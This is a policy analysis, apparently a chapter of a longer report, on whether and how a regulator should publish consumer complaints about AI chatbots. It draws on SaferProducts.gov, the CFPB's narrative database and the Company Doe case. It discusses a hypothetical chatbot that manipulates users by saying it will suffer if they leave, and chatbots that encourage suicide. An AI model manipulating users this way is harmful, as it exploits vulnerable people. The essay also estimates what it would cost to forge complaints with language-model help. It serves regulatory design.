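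The legal theory partly explains why the number of complaints mattered so little. To prove deception, a state has to show that OpenAI made untrue claims about its product and, under some laws, what the company knew. Internal documents are better evidence of this than any number of complaints. To prove manipulation under the EU's AI Act, a regulator would need evidence of how the chatbot affected people's decisions, and complaints would at least help it find those people.

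The eight suits filed on one day are a template family. The states worked together and share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The allegations may still be true, but the eight attorneys general are relying largely on the same evidence, so a reader should not count the suits as eight separate findings.

OpenAI replies that it has built age-specific protections, parental controls and break reminders into ChatGPT, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. A small group could still spend many hours a day on it, and those are the teenagers the states are worried about. Newsroom America expects the company to also argue that the people who were harmed were already in crisis before they used ChatGPT. Some surely were, and chat logs alone can't show what would have happened to them without it. But OpenAI's records of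 its own experiments might show whether particular versions of the chatbot left vulnerable users worse off.

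## What to publish about companies that are complained about

The states that sued OpenAI made their allegations public when they filed, and their lawyers are accountable for what they allege. The administrator of a complaint channel holds thousands of weaker allegations and has to decide which ones outsiders may read and when.

Publishing complaints lets journalists and academics find patterns that staff overlooked. A woman who blames herself for her trouble with a companion app may also recognise the same trouble in a stranger's account. But publication can damage a company that did nothing wrong, and it makes sabotage profitable. If a competitor expects to make $200,000 from a forged alarm, that money comes from customers who hear about the alarm.

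### SaferProducts.gov

Until 2008, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) withheld most complaints about household goods because the law restricted what it could disclose about a named product. Consumer Federation of America's *Joint Comments* (2026), written with two other groups, says families went on using products that the manufacturers and the agency knew were hazardous. In 2008, Congress ordered CPSC to build a public database and exempted consumers' reports from the restrictions. The database, SaferProducts.gov, opened in March 2011. The exemption doesn't cover the hazard reports that companies must file.

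Under the U.S. Code, consumers, government agencies, health professionals, child service providers and public safety bodies may report to CPSC. They must describe the product and the harm, name the manufacturer, give their contact details, confirm that the report is true as far as they know, and agree to publication. CPSC never publishes their names, and it passes them to the manufacturer only with written consent. "Harm" means injury, illness or death, or the risk of them, so a widower who lost only money to a chatbot that pleaded with him would not qualify.

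A complete report then goes through these steps:

1. CPSC sends it to the manufacturer within five business days if practicable.
2. The manufacturer may comment and ask CPSC to publish the comment with the report. It may also claim that the report reveals a trade secret or is materially inaccurate.
3. CPSC publishes the report by the tenth business day after sending it. A claim of inaccuracy can delay this by up to five days, and so can a missing model or serial number.
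4. If staff later decide that something in a published report is materially inaccurate, they have seven business days to correct it, remove it or add an explanation.

Information is materially inaccurate if it is false or misleading and important enough to affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the product. According to CPSC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, whoever claims that a report is materially inaccurate has to prove it, and staff would rather correct a report than exclude it. If the deadline arrives before staff have decided, they publish the report and correct it later if necessary, so a company can't keep a report off the site merely by disputing it.

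### How often companies dispute a report

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the database's first four months. CPSC had received 5,464 reports by 7 July 2011 and published 1,847 of them, mostly because the others lacked required information. Companies had made 223 claims of material inaccuracy. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2011) gives the outcomes:

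| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 149 |
| – report named the wrong manufacturer | 119 |
| – report described no harm or risk of harm | 14 |
| – report did not show that the product caused the problem | 5 |
| – product outside CPSC's remit | 4 |
| Accepted in part | 18 |
| Rejected | 43 |

CPSC accepted three quarters of the claims at least in part, but most of those corrected a simple mix-up about who made the product. Disputes about cause rarely succeeded. In one that did, a service technician had traced a gas leak to a loose pipe, not the stove the report blamed. CPSC rejected 35 of the 43 unsuccessful claims because the company had not proved its case.

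A chatbot database with the same rules would have the opposite mix of errors. Users know which chatbot they used, so few would name the wrong company, but many could be wrong about the cause. If a user blamed Chatbot K for insomnia, K's company would have to prove that something else kept the user awake, usually without knowing who the user was. Most such reports would stay on the site whether or not they were right.

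Claims of inaccuracy seem to have become rarer. CPSC's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates 10,078 reports and 191 claims a year, or about one claim for every 53 reports, compared with one for every 25 in 2011. The notice doesn't include the number of claims that succeed. Reports may have become more accurate, or companies may have decided contesting them isn't worth the effort. CPSC estimates that a report takes 12 minutes to file on the website and a claim takes 165 minutes. At those rates, a competitor could file 75 forged reports in 15 hours, and the target would need about 206 hours to contest them one by one.

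Commenting is easier, and many companies do it. An early analysis cited by Consumer Federation of America (2018) found company comments on 53% of reports. Officials told GAO that many comments simply gave a toll-free number and asked the person to call.

### Company Doe v. Public Citizen

In 2011 a company sued under the name "Company Doe" to keep a single report out of the database. A local government agency had told CPSC that an infant's death was linked to one of the company's products. The company claimed that the report was confusing and contradictory. It rejected every redacted version CPSC proposed, and sued when CPSC prepared to publish.

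The company also asked the court to seal the case, arguing that an open lawsuit would reveal what it was suing to keep private. The case stayed sealed for the nine months the judge took to rule on the request. In July 2012 the judge decided for the company, holding that the report did not describe a harm "relating to the use" of the product and was materially inaccurate. The court permanently barred CPSC from publishing the report. Three months later it released its opinion with the company's proposed redactions, which removed nearly all the facts.

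CPSC dropped its appeal, but Public Citizen and two other consumer groups challenged the secrecy. In *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), the Fourth Circuit ordered the whole case unsealed. It knew of no case in which a company's bare allegation of reputational harm had outweighed the public's First Amendment right of access to court records. The ban on publishing the report stayed in force because nobody was still appealing it. The baby-carrier maker Ergobaby then identified itself as Company Doe, according to Mondaq's *Looking to Litigate in Secret*.

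The company had a fair complaint, since the court found the report materially inaccurate. The report came from a public agency with no evident motive to harm the company, so a rule that trusted official sources would not have prevented the problem. But until the appeals court ruled in April 2014, more than two years after the company sued, nobody outside the case could check whether the company was right or whether other parents needed a warning. The consumer groups could challenge the sealing of only those documents they knew about from the redacted opinion.

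A regulator of chatbots cannot stop a company from suing, but it can publish a running total of the reports and findings it has withheld, corrected or removed, with the reason for each. The Consumer Product Safety Commission already has to give Congress yearly totals of the reports it receives, posts, and corrects or removes.

### The database today

SaferProducts.gov is still running, and anyone can download all the data it publishes, according to CPSC, which runs it. CPSC itself is weaker after more than a year of cuts, described in Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026). The database also covers only a small share of injuries. US emergency departments treat over 70,000 injuries a year associated with nursery products alone, about seven times the number of reports CPSC receives on all products.

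In February 2026 the consumer groups asked for charts showing ordinary users trends by product and company, and recommended the CFPB's complaint database as a model. CPSC replied that it would consider the idea, and six months later the CFPB removed its own charts.

### The end of published CFPB narratives

On 14 August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing complaint narratives and the charts based on complaint data. It said that narratives tell one side of the story and that it has no practical way to verify them. It also said that they come from an unrepresentative group of unhappy customers and do not always describe a violation of the law. The CFPB concluded that publishing them had little use, misled consumers and needlessly harmed companies' reputations.

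Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) also reports the industry's view that some complaints named the wrong company, and that many people assume a complaint on a government website must be valid. Companies could already return complaints that weren't about them, which should have limited the number of misdirected complaints. The concern that people assume complaints are valid is harder to dismiss, and a disclaimer probably does little about it.

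The National Consumer Law Center objected in *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* that journalists, legislators and law enforcement agencies used the narratives to find abuses, and that people had consented to publication. Mike Litt of the consumer group PIRG argues that companies fix problems because complaints are public, and notes that nearly six million people have received some relief. That figure is weak evidence for his claim, because the CFPB also sends each complaint privately to the company and requires an answer.

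The law still requires a public complaint database, and the announcement covers only the narratives and charts, so it does not affect coded entries such as the company, the product and how the company responded. The CFPB will move previously published narratives to its Freedom of Information Act reading room. It will keep collecting new narratives and sharing them with other agencies, and it will release some data in response to information requests.

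The CFPB's criticisms of narratives apply at least as well to the counts, which remain public. The same unhappy customers produce both, and nobody verifies either. The narratives also helped outsiders judge the counts, since McKenna needed the text to find out how many complaints were copies. Outsiders will now see millions of complaints about credit bureaus with much less evidence of how many share a template. If the aim was to avoid misleading people, keeping the redacted text and removing the raw totals would have made more sense.

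### What publication does to companies and customers

The most relevant study of customers is *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* by Yiwei Dou and Yongoh Roh. They found that after the CFPB first published mortgage complaints in March 2013, mortgage applications fell more at banks with more complaints in a local market. The effect was stronger in markets with more sophisticated consumers and stronger competition among lenders, and for banks with more severe complaints.

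Customers could not read complaint narratives at the time, because the CFPB began publishing them only in 2015. The study is therefore evidence that coded entries can affect where people take their business, but it cannot show whether narratives have an additional effect. It also doesn't show that the banks deserved to lose customers. Customers who react to genuine complaints would presumably react to forged ones too.

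Other events could explain part of the result. In 2012, five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement over foreclosure abuses, and some customers may have avoided lenders because of the news. Comparing banks before and after publication reduces this problem but can't remove it.

Such an effect can disappear on closer study, as it did with restaurant hygiene grades. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display the grades in 1998, and the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that this cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. But in 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found the same drop in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades appeared, so admissions were bound to fall even without them.

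Publishing complaint rates may have a weaker effect on companion chatbots than on mortgages. A person choosing a lender compares offers, but someone attached to a companion is unlikely to look up its complaint rate. The rates would mostly reach people who have not yet signed up, along with journalists, investors and parents.

### Four ways to publish reports about AI products

| What the regulator publishes | What a saboteur learns or gains | What outside researchers lose |
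|---|---|---|
| The text of every report | Publicity from a single forgery, and genuine complaints to imitate | Only reports whose authors refuse consent |
| Complaints per user, as they arrive | Whether the alarm has gone off, and a quick way to make a small rival look bad | The stories, and the means to spot copied letters |
| Patterns, after staff have checked them | Little, unless the forgeries survive the checks | Any pattern that staff missed or wrongly dismissed |
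| Text, to vetted researchers only | Little, unless it controls a researcher | Speed, and access for many journalists and amateurs |

A competitor needs about 75 forged reports to set off a false alarm about K, but if the regulator publishes the raw text of every report, one vivid forgery on its website may be enough for a news story. The competitor can also see which of its forgeries passed the identity checks, and can have a language model imitate the style of hundreds of genuine complaints.

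Publishing a complaint can also expose the victim, even with the name removed, because K's company can search its logs for any sentence the complaint quotes from the chatbot. The CFPB already tells a bank which customer complained, but a user who confided in a companion app may have complained only because the regulator promised not to tell the company.

**Counts adjusted for user numbers.** K drew 24 complaints per 100,000 users in the quarter, and its four rivals together drew 8.4. A rate is much fairer than a raw total, but it depends on how staff count the 100 identical letters. If they count them as one complaint, K's rate falls to 14.1.

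Forgers can easily inflate a small product's complaint rate. If a rival has 100,000 users and 8 complaints, twenty forged reports would raise its rate from 8 to 28 per 100,000 users, above K's. The sequential test would still need far more evidence to raise an alarm.

Publishing up-to-date counts would also undo the benefit of checking alarms in private. Anyone who knows the test and sees that K has 240 of 1,000 reports can work out that it has passed the alarm threshold of 220. Hiding the counts does less to make forgery expensive. A competitor who didn't know that K had 141 honest reports, and assumed it had only its base share of the 901 reports, would send 138 forgeries instead of 75. With US phone numbers at $0.26 each, the extra forgeries would cost about $16.

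**Patterns released after checking.** Forging reports achieves little if the regulator names K only after checking the alarm. But outsiders then depend entirely on the regulator's diligence. Under this policy, the bank examiners who accepted Wells Fargo's explanation for 700 complaints would have published nothing.

Vetted researchers could be given access to complaint data, much as the EU's Digital Services Act gives them access to data held by very large online platforms. Under the Act, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. National regulators decide who qualifies, so platforms can't pick which researchers study them.

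The same requirements would exclude useful people. McKenna, as a blogger, might not have qualified to study the CFPB's narratives, and a magazine such as Gizmodo might not qualify. A chatbot regulator should judge applicants by their plan and their conflicts of interest, not by their employer. A body outside the regulator should make the decision, because the research may embarrass the regulator.

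### Publishing the reports about Chatbot K

The regulator should keep the raw text private and combine the other three methods. It could publish complaint rates for all five chatbots on the same day, six months after each quarter ends. The delay must be the same for every product, because holding back K's figures alone would reveal the alarm. Each product would have two rates, one that counts copied letters as a single complaint and one that counts every separate person. For K these would be 14.1 and up to 24, depending on how many of the 100 senders are real. The regulator should also publish the user numbers and the rule for matching copies, so others can redo the calculation.

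If the checks confirm that K manipulates its users, the regulator should name it without waiting for the six-month date. K's company could have ten business days to comment and up to five more if it claims an error, which it would have to prove, as at SaferProducts.gov. Its comment would appear next to the finding. If test conversations show that a chatbot encourages suicide, the regulator should warn the public at once and publish the company's reply when it arrives.

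Victims can still recognise their own case without reading anyone's complaint. Staff can describe the pattern in their own words, for example "the chatbot says it will suffer if the user leaves", and support the description with replies from test accounts, which don't expose any real user.

Alarms that staff close without finding a violation are harder to handle. Researchers need to know why staff closed them, but naming a cleared product could revive the suspicion. The regulator could publish the explanation and the check behind it without naming the product, although in a market of five chatbots people may guess which one. If the alarm has already leaked, the regulator should name the product and announce the result as prominently as it would have announced a violation.
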